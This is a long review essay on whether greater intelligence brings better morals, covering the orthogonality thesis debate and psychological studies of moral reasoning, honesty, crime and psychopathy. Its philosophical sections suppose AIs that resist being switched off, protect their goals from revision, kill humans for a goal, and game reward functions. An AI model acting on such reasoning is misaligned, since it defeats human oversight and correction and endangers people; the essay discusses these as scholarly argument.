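Instrumental intelligence fits the orthogonality thesis because being good at finding means does not limit which ends an agent pursues. Müller and Cannon doubt that this kind of intelligence could threaten humanity by itself. A chess program can play better than any human while knowing nothing about the rest of the world, not even what the pieces look like, so it cannot plan to protect its power supply. A mind with general intelligence could make such plans, but it could presumably also examine its goal and give it up.

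They explain the difference in terms of frames, meaning what an agent treats as relevant to its problem. A foot soldier looks for good ways to follow his orders and stay alive. A general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and she may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war.

This example supports less than they need, because the general is still trying to win the war and has only swapped one means for another. She would be questioning her final goal if she asked whether victory was worth having. The case of the adult who lets a child win at chess has the same weakness.

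Müller and Cannon reply, in effect, that once a mind can widen its frame, there is no obvious place for it to stop. They imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level. On the view they criticise, some thoughts are open to this AI and others are not. Their list has 14, including these:

| Thoughts it supposedly could have | Thoughts it supposedly could not have |
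|---|---|
| I can't win if someone turns me off. | Winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery. |
| I can rob a bank and bribe my opponent. | Stabbing a person hurts them, so I should avoid it. |
| Killing all humans would improve my chances. | Some things matter more than my winning at Go. |

They call the line between the two groups arbitrary, and part of it is. An AI capable of taking over the world would surely know that stabbing hurts people, because it would need that fact to predict how they would react. But its thinking might stop short of the other thoughts, because wondering whether Go matters doesn't help it win, whereas realising that it can't win while switched off does.

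Müller and Cannon see four ways to defend the orthogonality thesis for general intelligence: intelligent agents might be unable to reflect on their goals, might be able to but not do so, might reflect on them but never revise them, or might revise them but not act on the revision. They reject all four because people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. But this shows only that general intelligence is compatible with changing one's goals, not that it requires doing so. The orthogonality thesis requires only that a mind could be generally intelligent and never change its goals.

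### Häggström's reply

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Olle Häggström (2021) argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals. Ethics is a domain of interest, so by definition a superintelligence would reason about it better than people do. He also agrees that it would act on whatever goals it ended up with, because he uses "goal" for whatever an AI acts to achieve.

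He leaves open how often it would reflect on its final goals. People seem to do this more than other animals, which might suggest that a more intelligent mind would do it even more. But that could depend on how its designers build it.

His main argument is that reflection would rarely lead to revision. Suppose an AI that wants to maximise paperclips wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It needs a standard for "better", and because it hasn't changed its goal yet, that standard is still the number of paperclips. Keeping its current goal will nearly always lead to more of them, so it will nearly always keep that goal. Bostrom likewise argues that most agents have an instrumental reason to protect their final goals, since they are more likely to achieve a goal if they still have it later.

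In exceptional cases, an AI can best serve its current goal by replacing it. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that threatens to smash the paperclip maximiser and destroy every paperclip it finds, unless the maximiser changes its goal to preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser obeys, the stronger AI will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Sweden's Mount Kebnekaise. The maximiser obeys because doing so will result in more paperclips than refusing. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives other cases in which an AI has strategic reasons to change its goal.

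Bostrom adds more everyday examples of agents with reasons to change their final goals. An agent that wants others to trust it might make keeping its promises a final goal, and let them check that it has adopted this goal. Someone who wants to become a compassionate person has a goal about her own goals. A couple who don't much like children may decide to have one, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake. In each case, though, the new goal appeals to the agent because of something it already wants.

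Häggström then turns to the list of thoughts about Go, which could be "accessible" to an AI in two senses. The AI might be able to consider whether a thought is true, or it might also be able to conclude that it is. He thinks a superintelligence could consider anything that people can. Whether it could reach the conclusion depends on whether the thought is true, since greater intelligence makes it harder to conclude, for example, that the moon is made of green cheese.

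One of the supposedly inaccessible thoughts is that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the thought is false, because the number of wins is held equal. An intelligent AI would reject it, just as it rejects the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. If "negative utility" means less pleasure and more suffering in the world, the AI could well conclude that the thought is true. Häggström expects it to answer "Yes, but so what" and carry on, much as the adviser agrees that fraud is wrong and carries on.

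He also suggests that people change their goals more readily than such an AI because they are confused about what they want. That may be true of someone who tries one career after another, but it fits less well with a man who stops hunting after watching an animal die slowly, since he seems to have learned something.

### Would a mind protect its goal?

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the paperclip maximiser could not see that preserving ecosystems was worthier by some more fundamental standard, and switch to that goal. Häggström answered that an AI that switched goals in this way would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips; its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier.

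Häggström later admits that this answer is somewhat circular. It assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal, such as making paperclips, which is part of the theory he is defending. If every AI that changed its goal for moral reasons is taken to have had a different goal all along, no example could count against the theory. He could avoid the circularity by treating stable goals as a prediction about the AIs people will build, but he would then need evidence for that prediction.

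Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) raise a different objection in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. They deny that instrumental rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button, and she doesn't press it. She paints on the first day, while she has the goal, and doesn't paint on the second, when she no longer has it. In their view, she never fails to take the means to a goal she has at the time.

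In an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic replies that Marian makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button, because at that moment she still wants the wall to be blue and her choice will prevent that.

The disagreement depends partly on whether an AI should evaluate the future by its current goal or by the goal it will have then. Suppose an AI that wants paperclips can make ten today and ten tomorrow, or make ten today, switch overnight to wanting cakes, and bake ten cakes tomorrow. If it scores both days by today's goal, keeping the goal scores 20 and switching scores 10. If it scores each day by the goal it has that day, both options score 20 and it has no reason to prefer either.

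The critic seems right about goals like Marian's. Marian wants the wall to be blue, which is different from wanting to do whatever she will feel like doing tomorrow. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also finds that instrumental rationality favours keeping one's desires, even for an agent whose desires are selected at random, but only as a bias. Even if Southan and colleagues are right that an agent may drop its goal without being irrational, that gives the agent no reason to take up a moral goal instead.

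### If there are moral truths

Müller and Cannon consider whether relativism could save the orthogonality thesis. If no goal is better than any other, an agent can't discover a better one by reflecting on its goals. They reply that people who warn about AI could then call human extinction bad only according to their own ethics, and couldn't discuss this with anyone who disagreed. Häggström calls this a straw man. He is sceptical of moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, yet says he argues about ethics almost every day.

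He concedes that moral realism could refute his position, but only if any sufficiently intelligent agent could also learn the moral truths, and learning them would compel it to act on them. He calls these three claims together the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If they all hold, the paperclip maximiser would give up making paperclips, unless filling the world with them was morally right.

The compulsion to act morally has to be stronger than moral internalism usually requires, because internalism usually requires only some motivation. An AI with a weak wish to spare people and a much stronger desire for paperclips would meet that requirement and still kill everyone.

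A perfectly moral AI might not be safe for people either. Häggström points out that if pleasure is all that matters, the AI would have strong moral reasons to convert matter, including human brains, into whatever yields the most pleasure per kilogram. *Against Coercion* (2026) similarly argues that if moral realism is true, an AI that was a genuine moral agent would adopt the objective values even if its designers disliked them.

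Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis could hold even if moral truths exist and motivate everyone who fully grasps them, because an agent might be superb at planning but lack some faculty needed to grasp them. This reply works for instrumental intelligence but is harder to reconcile with superintelligence, because an AI that surpassed people in virtually every domain would have to be worse than them at ethics. Müller and Cannon's complaint about two meanings of "intelligence" is strongest here. Häggström does not use Bostrom's reply, since he accepts that a superintelligence would be excellent at ethical reasoning.

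### The case for thinking that reason extends to morality

In *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2023) defends something close to the Tall Order. The blogger argues that if some things are worth pursuing and others are not, a mind far more intelligent than any human should discover which are which, and should pursue the worthwhile ones if it is fully rational. The blogger still gives the orthogonality thesis a probability of about 50 per cent.

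The main support for this view is that general reasoning extends to new subjects. Evolution shaped human minds for survival and reproduction, yet people use them to do mathematics and to see that indifference to one's own pain on future Tuesdays is irrational. An AI able to take over the world would have to know calculus, and would know that no bachelor can be married, though nobody discovers such truths by observation alone. If the AI can reason its way to them, it would be strange if it could not reason its way to moral truths.

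Bentham's Bulldog also objects that being able to imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser proves little. People can equally imagine someone who reasons perfectly about everything except evolution, which he denies, but they would still expect a very intelligent AI to accept evolution.

The comparison with mathematics has two weaknesses. Mathematicians can expose many errors by deriving a contradiction, but the coherent Caligula's values contain none. Reasoning that only removes inconsistencies might also lead minds with different starting values to different conclusions, even if one of those conclusions is the moral truth. A realist therefore has to say that a reasoner can do more than detect inconsistency, for example recognise directly that suffering is bad.

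The other weakness is that someone can know a truth without being motivated to act on it. Someone who learns that there are infinitely many prime numbers need not want to find another one. If moral truths are like mathematical truths, an AI could know all of them and remain indifferent. Realists who want to rule this out need a further argument that moral knowledge, unlike mathematical knowledge, motivates whoever has it.

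### Dung on moral knowledge and motive

Leonard Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, thinks critics have misread the orthogonality thesis. On his reading, the thesis is that intelligence is independent of final goals, which leaves open whether intelligence is independent of moral reasoning. A superintelligence might answer questions about what it ought to do better than anyone ever has, and write excellent ethics papers, without caring about what it ought to do. If it wants only paperclips, it has no motive to change.

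Dung compares an AI that keeps its final goal to a football player who wants his team to win. If the player stopped wanting that, he might join the other side, which would hurt the team he now supports. People do seem to revise their final goals at times. Dung replies first that people's real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they don't revise, so an AI that kept its goal would be no different from them. His second reply is that AI may differ from people, because processes unrelated to reasoning may fix an AI's goals but not a person's. The comparison with basic drives is doubtful because it leaves out most of what people usually mean by a final goal, such as their children's happiness.

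Dung then argues that even if moral realism is true, moral truths are knowable, and a strong form of internalism holds, on which a sincere moral judgement always motivates, it doesn't follow that a superintelligence would be moved to act morally. Internalism, he says, is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement, not a prediction about what an AI will do.

An internalist can accept that an AI could say killing is wrong and immediately start turning people into paperclips. She will only add that the AI was not really making a moral judgement, perhaps because it used "wrong" to mean "what people call wrong". The AI kills people whether or not she is right, and Dung remarks that her answer is "not comforting".

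The combination of views that Dung's opponents need, moral realism and internalism, is also less popular than either view alone. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27 per cent (.65 × .41) would hold both. Dung thinks realists are especially likely to reject internalism, which would make the real figure lower. Surveys don't settle philosophical questions, but these figures suggest that a philosopher can accept moral realism without having to believe that a superintelligence would be good.

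Dung's argument is less effective against the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond properly to evidence and learning to respond properly to ethically relevant facts may depend on each other. If they do, engineers might be unable to remove an AI's ethical responsiveness without damaging its general intelligence. Dung answers that understanding morality does not supply a motive. But if responding properly to someone's pain includes being moved by it, Dung is assuming what Railton questions. Dung also says that critics of the orthogonality thesis would have to show that some abilities can't be learned without particular goals. On this reading, Railton's suggestion is a claim of that kind, and it needs evidence about how minds learn.

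### Which goals would last?

The orthogonality thesis holds only that a highly intelligent mind could have a terrible goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives a modest version, that training a very capable AI does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for defending this modest claim and then relying on a stronger one about what AI is likely to be like.

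*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. It notes that classical decision theory makes the same assumption. In the adviser's calculation, for instance, her 20 per cent chance of being caught and the −300 she assigns to prison could each change without the other. Writing down a decision this way is convenient, but it doesn't prove whether or not minds work like that.

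Dung has some evidence that intelligence and ethical reflection can be separate in AI. Engineers often train AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a formula called a reward function scores the system's behaviour and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Engineers can train systems to do well on almost any reward function. Some systems have collected points in video games by moving in circles indefinitely instead of playing as the designers intended. Dung acknowledges that nobody knows whether an equally wide range of rewards could produce the ability to handle many complex tasks in the real world.

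It is also unclear whether a system trained this way wants the reward. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, points out that evolution selected people for reproduction, yet they invented birth control and built monasteries. The essay accepts that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is possible, but argues that a mind which keeps improving itself would be unlikely to remain one. Such a maximiser would have to keep working out what counted as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changed, and might then lose out to rivals that cared directly about becoming more capable.

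This argument predicts that goals will drift towards intelligence for its own sake, but the essay doesn't claim that such goals would include concern for humans. It therefore offers Müller and Cannon an account of how goals could change without ethics. The argument's weakest point, which the essay acknowledges, is that a paperclip maximiser might need to win only once. If it eliminated its rivals early, no competition would remain to change its goal.

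Häggström describes a range of possibilities for a mind that keeps revising its goal. The goal may eventually settle. The orthogonality thesis implies that the mind could settle on almost any goal, while the Tall Order implies that it could settle only on what morality requires. There might instead be a moderate number of goals it could settle on, some good for people and some terrible, and the outcome would depend on where the mind started.

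### Two kinds of intelligence, or an ability and a motive?

Häggström and Dung grant that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals. Müller and Cannon's argument must also assume that reflection would replace a bad goal with a better one. Realists can defend this assumption if reason can discover moral truths and discovering them motivates an agent strongly enough to act. Häggström's argument assumes that an agent judges a proposed goal by the goals it already has, and Dung's assumes that an agent can understand morality without caring about it.

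*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) divides the mind much as Müller and Cannon do, but draws the opposite conclusion about intelligence. It uses "intelligence" for pursuing a goal and "wisdom" for asking whether the goal is worth pursuing, and holds that an AI could have either without the other. These definitions make the orthogonality thesis easy to accept, but leave open whether wisdom is a further ability or a matter of what the AI wants.

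Offering an AI a reward can help show whether it is unable to examine its goal or only lacks a motive to act on the result. Suppose someone promises the paperclip maximiser a million paperclips for the best possible essay on whether paperclips are worth making. A superintelligent maximiser could write the essay, and might conclude that they are not. It would then take the reward and keep making paperclips, because it can examine its goal but has no motive to act on its conclusion. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports that a current model, told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, recognised that saving lives and preventing suffering mattered too. But an AI could give that kind of answer because it cares, or only because it knows what caring people would say.

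AlphaGo could not write the essay for any reward, so it makes sense to say that it lacks a kind of intelligence. A superintelligence is better described as having one broad ability and a separate motive, because the two sides largely agree about what it could work out and disagree about what it would then do. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) argues that an AI could intend to act morally without any of the feelings or desires that people associate with moral motivation.

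A realist can still insist that an AI that truly understood why suffering is bad could not be indifferent to it, so the indifferent essay-writer has failed to understand something. But if that failure never affected the AI's answers or predictions, only its conduct would reveal it, and it would be very hard to tell whether the AI didn't understand or didn't care.

Dung allows that intelligence and final goals could be independent in AI but not in humans. Even a convincing argument that a paperclip maximiser is possible would therefore leave open whether people who reason better tend to be more concerned about others.

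## Tests of moral reasoning and their link to intelligence

Psychologists have compared children's intelligence with their morals since at least the 1920s. To compare intelligence with moral reasoning, they have to score the reasoning, and they can't mark people's verdicts right or wrong without first settling the moral disputes in the test. The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg avoided this problem by scoring the reasons people gave for their verdicts.

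### Kohlberg's six stages

In Kohlberg's best-known story, a woman is dying, and a local inventor has a drug that could save her, but her husband, Heinz, can't afford it. The interviewer asks whether Heinz should steal it, and then keeps asking why. In 1958 Kohlberg proposed that people's answers develop through six stages, grouped into three levels. The reasons below are invented to illustrate them.

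| Level | Stage | A typical reason |
|---|---|---|
| Preconventional | 1 | He shouldn't steal it, because he would go to prison. |
| Preconventional | 2 | He should, because he needs his wife and she would do the same for him. |
| Conventional | 3 | He should, because a good husband looks after his wife. |
| Conventional | 4 | He shouldn't, because society depends on people obeying the law. |
| Postconventional | 5 | He should, because property laws exist to protect people's basic interests, and here the law fails to. |
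| Postconventional | 6 | He should, because anyone who might turn out to be either the inventor or the wife would put life before property. |

Whether someone thinks Heinz should steal the drug doesn't determine their stage. Someone could give a stage 5 reason for not stealing it, for example that Heinz would be bypassing a fair procedure for distributing scarce medicine. Kohlberg described the postconventional level as an effort to find principles that hold regardless of who is in authority or which group one belongs to (quoted in Dunkel, Gladden and Mathes, 2016, *Sex Differences in Moral Reasoning*).

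Placing such principles at the top is a moral claim as well as a psychological one. In *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) agree with Kohlberg that the higher stages are philosophically better. They also list his critics, some of whom think he mistook a political ideology, or his own culture's outlook, for maturity.

A further, practical weakness of the interviews is that people in every country rarely give answers at stage 5 or 6. Rest and colleagues point out that an interview makes people construct an argument from scratch, which is harder than recognising a good one. An interview may therefore underrate a sound moral thinker who isn't good with words, and this alone would make the scores correlate with verbal ability.

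### The Defining Issues Test

James Rest, who divided morality into four components, developed a written alternative in the 1970s called the Defining Issues Test (DIT). The original version has six stories and supplies 12 considerations for each. People rate how important each consideration is and then rank the four most important.

One story concerns a man who escaped from prison and has led an exemplary life since. Should someone report him? A test-taker might rank four considerations like this (the wording is invented):

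| Rank | Consideration | Principled? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Would sending him back respect his basic rights? | Yes | 4 |
| 2 | Do citizens have a legal duty to report fugitives? | No | 0 |
| 3 | What rules on punishment could everyone accept as fair? | Yes | 2 |
| 4 | Has he been a good friend to the person who recognised him? | No | 0 |

Only principled considerations, meaning those that belong to stage 5 or 6, earn points: 4 for the one ranked first, 3 for second, 2 for third and 1 for fourth. This person gets 6 points out of 10. If they get 18 points on the other five stories, their total is 24 out of 60, for a P score (P for "principled") of 40 per cent.

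The P score does not measure how highly people rate considerations of personal interest. *Alchemy and Beyond* (Rest, Thoma and colleagues, 1997) proposed a newer index, N2, which is also higher when people rate these considerations lower than principled ones.

Kohlberg teased researchers who used the DIT by comparing it to alchemy, because he doubted that ratings and rankings could yield anything so valuable. But the rankings do seem to roughly follow his sequence of stages. *Stages of moral judgment development* applied a statistical model to 55,319 DIT records and found that the order of the stages in the data fitted the theory well. This supports the order in which people come to favour each kind of reason, but it can't show that the later kinds are morally better.

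Some of the considerations sound lofty but mean nothing, and are included to catch people who try to score high by choosing whatever sounds most impressive. They would not catch the adviser, who can tell a principled consideration from an empty one.

### Moral reasoning or verbal ability?

Corcoran, O'Flaherty and colleagues (2019), in *Conceptualizing and measuring social and emotional learning*, combined 18 studies of 6,992 people and found an average correlation of .24 between DIT scores and academic ability, which accounts for about 6 per cent of the variance. Few of the studies measured ability with intelligence tests. Half used the ACT, an American college entrance test, or an equivalent, and four used grades.

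The figure may be too low for people in general, because college students vary less in ability. If ability varied one and a half times as much in the whole population as among students, the same relationship would produce a correlation of about .35, or 12 per cent of the variance.

The test may have a problem even if its average link to intelligence is weak. The psychologist David Lykken had asked whether findings about Kohlberg's stages would hold if researchers accounted for verbal intelligence. Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow (1995), in *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct From Verbal Ability*, examined this question in two groups of adolescents from the top 0.5 per cent in intellectual ability. These adolescents got higher DIT scores than their average peers and even college freshmen four or five years older.

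Their advantage appeared to come from verbal ability and not from the other psychological traits that Sanders and colleagues measured. Sanders and colleagues called the DIT "simply another way of measuring verbal ability" (quoted by Corcoran and colleagues).

Stephen Thoma, Darcia Narvaez, James Rest and Pitt Derryberry replied in 1999 that DIT scores predict things that verbal ability doesn't. Suppose the DIT correlates at .40 with verbal ability, and verbal ability correlates at .20 with a helpful behaviour (both figures are invented). If verbal ability were the only link between the DIT and the behaviour, they would correlate at .40 × .20 = .08. A correlation of .30 would mean that the DIT also measured something else relevant to the behaviour. According to the Center for the Study of Ethical Development's *About the DIT*, the test does predict differences in education, behaviour and several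 other outcomes beyond what verbal ability explains.

Both sides could be right about their own evidence, since verbal ability may explain why gifted teenagers do well on the DIT while other influences explain most of the differences among everyone else. The test's reliability is about .80, so roughly 80 per cent of the variation in scores is consistent and not random error. Academic ability accounts for only a small part of this consistent variation, so Sanders and colleagues' strongest statement looks wrong. Their advice to measure verbal ability alongside moral reasoning is still sound.

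It is less clear what makes up the rest of the variation, but some of it may be political. The Center for the Study of Ethical Development reports correlations of .40 to .65 between DIT scores and political attitudes, whereas Corcoran and colleagues found an average correlation of only −.07 with conservatism across 14 studies. Most of these studies asked people to rate themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. Views on particular questions, such as free speech or the rights of accused people, may overlap more with what the DIT counts as principled than self-placement does.

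Education seems to matter more than academic ability. The Center attributes 30 to 50 per cent of the variance in DIT scores to level of education, in samples ranging from junior high school pupils to people with doctorates. People in these samples also differ in age and ability, so schooling itself probably explains only part of that variance.

The kind of intelligence researchers measure also matters. Rest thought the link was stronger when a study included verbal intelligence, and the DIT requires the reading level of a 12- or 13-year-old. In a Finnish study that Corcoran and colleagues cite, scores on Raven's matrices, a test of fluid intelligence, did not predict moral reasoning. But another study they cite found no reliable link with verbal ability either. Dunkel and colleagues found that intelligence predicted the level of moral reasoning among boys in early adolescence but not among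 girls. The evidence suggests that moral reasoning is tied more closely to verbal ability, but it is not conclusive.

### Gifted pupils and younger children

Much of the evidence that bright children reason better about morality comes from programmes for gifted pupils. Frances Karnes and K. Eliot Brown gave the DIT and a Wechsler intelligence test to gifted pupils and reported in 1981 that the pupils seemed to reach a relatively high stage of moral reasoning early. Many other researchers gave no intelligence test and instead used membership of a gifted programme as the sign of high intelligence, though teachers had often chosen the members.

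Teachers may nominate children for gifted programmes who work hard, behave well or come from families that discuss ideas. Any of these could raise a moral reasoning score. *Intelligence and Moral Development* criticises researchers for often equating giftedness with intelligence without specifying the kind of gift. A programme could select for musical ability, for example.

Narvaez reported in 1993 that pupils with high academic ability tended to do better on the DIT, but ability did not consistently predict their scores. This would be expected if pupils need a certain amount of ability to follow principled arguments but may still prefer other reasons when they have it. Her sample was highly selected, since it included pupils from a private preparatory school.

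Age can matter more than intelligence in children's moral judgement. Fair and Fasko describe a 1956 study by Shumsky in which highly intelligent pupils did better than average ones on two of four measures of moral judgement. On those two measures, older pupils of average intelligence also did better than younger pupils of high intelligence.

Beißert and Hasselhorn tried to avoid several of these problems in 2016. They interviewed 129 German children aged 6 to 8 and tested their intelligence with figures instead of words. Just over half the children came from programmes for the gifted, but the researchers used individual scores, which ranged from 82 to 145.

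The stories in the interview were closer to a child's life than the Heinz dilemma. In each, a child steals another child's sweets, refuses to share, hides someone's belongings or picks on somebody. The interviewer asked whether the act was okay and why, then how the listener would feel after doing it and why.

The researchers scored moral motivation from the children's answers about feelings. Children scored 0 if they expected to feel good because sweets are nice, 1 if they expected to feel bad because they feared the teacher, and 2 if they expected to feel bad because the other child would be hurt.

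All 129 children judged all four acts to be wrong. Intelligence did not reliably predict how often they gave moral reasons for that judgement. Its correlation with moral motivation was .04, so more intelligent children were no more likely to say that committing one of the acts would trouble them for the victim's sake.

The sample is too small to rule out a weak link. The true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −.14 to .21, and the top of that range is close to the average of .24 for the DIT. The stories also have an obvious wrongdoer, whereas Heinz must choose between saving a life and obeying the law. Intelligence may help people weigh conflicting principles without making them feel worse about stealing. And a child who says "I'd feel bad because it would hurt him" might still steal.

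### Endorsing a moral intuition

A third kind of test asks people which moral values they hold. According to moral foundations theory, people's judgements rest on six kinds of intuition. Care and equality protect individuals. Proportionality (rewards should match what people deserve), loyalty, authority and purity hold groups together, and are called the binding foundations.

Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates compared these values with intelligence in *Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults* (2025). In their first study, 463 people filled in a questionnaire about moral foundations and took tests of verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning about two weeks later. In the second, 857 people completed both in one session, and the researchers published their hypotheses in advance. People with higher general ability endorsed all six foundations less strongly. The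 coefficients were −.24 for the binding foundations and −.19 for the individual ones in the first study, and −.25 and −.18 in the second.

If these coefficients are read as correlations, ability accounts for about 6 per cent of the variance in binding values and 3 or 4 per cent in individual values. The links are weak but consistent. Why do brighter people seem to score higher on the DIT but lower on these values?

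The DIT gives points for preferring certain reasons, while the foundations questionnaire records how strongly people agree with a value. An older version of the questionnaire includes the statement "People should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed." A woman might disagree because she has thought about how often disgust leads people to persecute harmless neighbours, and a man might disagree because he doesn't care what anyone does to anybody. Both would get the same low mark for purity, although only the woman has reasoned about it.

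Someone who reasons carefully about morality can therefore score low on purity. Low scores for care and equality are harder to explain this way, since few people conclude through reasoning that suffering doesn't matter. *Bound Together for God and Country* (Reynolds, 2020) proposed that people who seldom question their intuitions would endorse the binding foundations in particular. Zakharin and Bates found the decline in both groups of foundations.

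The researchers favour the explanation that higher ability weakens people's reliance on moral intuitions in general. Their studies can't show this, because they measured ability and values without changing either. Dolan (2025), in *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds*, mentions the reverse possibility, that people without strong moral intuitions are drawn to intellectual pursuits. How people answer questionnaires might also matter. If brighter people are more reluctant to fully endorse sweeping statements, they would score lower on all six foundations even if they cared just as much about other people.

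*Cognitive Ability and Personal Values* (Anglim and Marty, 2024) analysed a much larger sample of 15,552 Australian adults who took tests of ability, personality and values as part of a job application. According to PsyPost, and in contrast to the British result, the more intelligent applicants tended to value benevolence more. They also tended to value independent thought more, though all the links were weak. Applicants have a reason to present themselves as kind, and the more intelligent ones may be better at it. Together, the British and Australian results give little reason to expect a strong link in either direction between intelligence and how much people say they value others' welfare.

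Intelligence also seems to be a poor predictor of people's verdicts in hard moral cases. Some dilemmas ask whether it is right to kill one person to save several. In *Bright mind, moral mind*, Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues (2019) found in three studies that intelligence was unrelated to the preference for saying yes, although psychologists had often supposed that deliberate reasoning leads people to that answer.

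### From moral reasoning to conduct

People who reason at a high stage might still behave badly. The Center for the Study of Ethical Development cites a review in which DIT scores had a statistically significant link with 37 of 47 measures of behaviour. Chance alone would produce only two or three such links at the usual threshold, so the scores are almost certainly at least somewhat connected to behaviour.

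But a statistically significant link can be weak. In a sample of 400 people, a correlation of .10 is just large enough to be significant, and it accounts for 1 per cent of the variance. An employer therefore can't judge from a count of significant results how far to trust a high scorer with money. Schooling could also produce some of these links, if educated people both score higher on the DIT and have jobs that reward professional conduct.

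The subject matter of a moral reasoning test limits what it can predict. Rest and colleagues distinguish "macromorality", which concerns laws, institutions and relations between strangers, from "micromorality", which concerns everyday dealings such as keeping appointments and being considerate. They think Kohlberg's approach is more useful for macromorality. Admirable views on due process may not predict whether someone is honest with their spouse.

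### Are brighter people more honest?

Hartshorne and May's experiments of the 1920s measured conduct more directly. Many gave schoolchildren a seemingly safe chance to cheat. In some, pupils marked their own test papers, unaware that the researchers had already recorded the original answers. A child who cheated in one situation was often honest in another, so a single test was a poor measure of a child's character.

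Fair and Fasko summarise a 1941 account by Albert Wiggam, in which brighter children were more honest overall. Wiggam took this as evidence that moral character improves with intelligence. But a pupil who already knows the answers has little to gain by changing them, so a fairer test would use questions on which all the children were equally ignorant. Wiggam also wrote that brilliant children choose the right conduct because they see that it "promises the best consequences". If he meant the best consequences for themselves, he was describing prudence, and such children would presumably cheat if they stood to gain from it.

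A newer experiment gives no advantage to people who know the right answers. People roll a die in private, report the number and receive a reward that depends on it. Fair dice average 3.5, so if a large group reports an average of 4.2, some members have almost certainly lied, though nobody can tell which ones.

When the economists Bradley Ruffle and Yossef Tobol ran a version of this game in Israel, the smarter participants tended to cheat only a little. The Independent compares them with Swiss students in an earlier experiment, who also told small lies but seldom claimed a six. The researchers who ran that experiment suggested that a small lie might be easier to get away with. A clever person who rolls a two and reports a four may be limiting the lie out of conscience, or because a four looks less suspicious than a six.

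Employers have tried to measure honesty with questionnaires. *The Relationship between Intelligence, Honesty, and Theft Admissions* summarises two studies of a test meant to identify job applicants likely to steal. Scores had no significant relationship with the applicants' level of education, which served as a proxy for intelligence. Education is a rough substitute for IQ, and applicants can usually tell which answers an employer would like.

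### Intelligence and crime

The link between intelligence and crime is better documented. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime*, note that researchers have consistently found more violent and antisocial behaviour among people with lower cognitive ability. They studied 700,514 men born in Sweden between 1961 and 1975, comparing their scores on the military's tests at age 18 with their convictions for violent crime up to 2009.

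Differences in moral concern could explain such a link, but it could also arise if less intelligent men cared just as much about the people they hurt. Boys from poor or violent homes may be more likely both to score low on intelligence tests and to get into fights. Low scores may also lead to failure at school, then to unemployment and the company of other young men with little to lose.

The link remained when earlier researchers adjusted for parents' income and similar measures. But income is a crude measure of upbringing, so Frisell and colleagues also compared brothers, who share much of their upbringing, including parts that no one has recorded. The link was weaker between brothers than in the population as a whole but did not disappear, so family background seems to explain part of it. Brothers can still differ in schooling, friends, head injuries and self-control, so the remaining link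 is not a measure of conscience.

Besides crime, background can affect attitudes to other people. *What Childhood Leaves Behind*, a study of 24,140 British adults, found that those with disadvantaged childhoods had lower cognitive ability and less trust in others. Hardship had lowered both, so someone who saw only the adult scores might wrongly conclude that intelligence makes people trusting.

Convictions also depend on whether offenders are caught. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 men with high IQs commit an assault, as do 100 of 1,000 men with low IQs. If the courts convict 20 offenders from the high-IQ group and 40 from the low-IQ group, the low-IQ group's conviction rate will be twice as high although both groups offended at the same rate. Nobody knows the real difference in detection, and violence is harder to conceal than fraud. The adviser would appear in the records as a law-abiding woman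 with a high IQ until someone reported her.

A better test of concern for others would be to give people of similar schooling and income a chance to take money, apparently unseen, from a stranger who needed it. If the more intelligent people took less, poverty and ignorance of the rules would be unlikely explanations, but they might have been quicker to suspect that they were being watched.

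## Intelligence scores in psychopathy

Researchers can also test the intelligence of people who show little concern for others, such as people with psychopathy. This group should score well below average if intelligence brings moral concern with it, and above average if manipulating others takes unusual intelligence.

### Checklists and questionnaires

The standard measure is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, by the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare. A trained rater usually interviews the person, reads their prison or hospital files, and scores 20 items as 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (present). Totals therefore run from 0 to 40. As Pérez, Herrero and colleagues explain, Hare's 2003 revision sorts most of the items into four facets:

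| Facet | Typical items | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | Superficial charm, grandiosity, lying, manipulation | 8 |
| Affective | Lack of remorse, lack of empathy, refusal to accept responsibility | 8 |
| Lifestyle | Impulsiveness, need for stimulation, living off others | 10 |
| Antisocial | Behaviour problems in childhood, many kinds of crime | 10 |

Two items, which concern sexual and marital history, belong to no facet.

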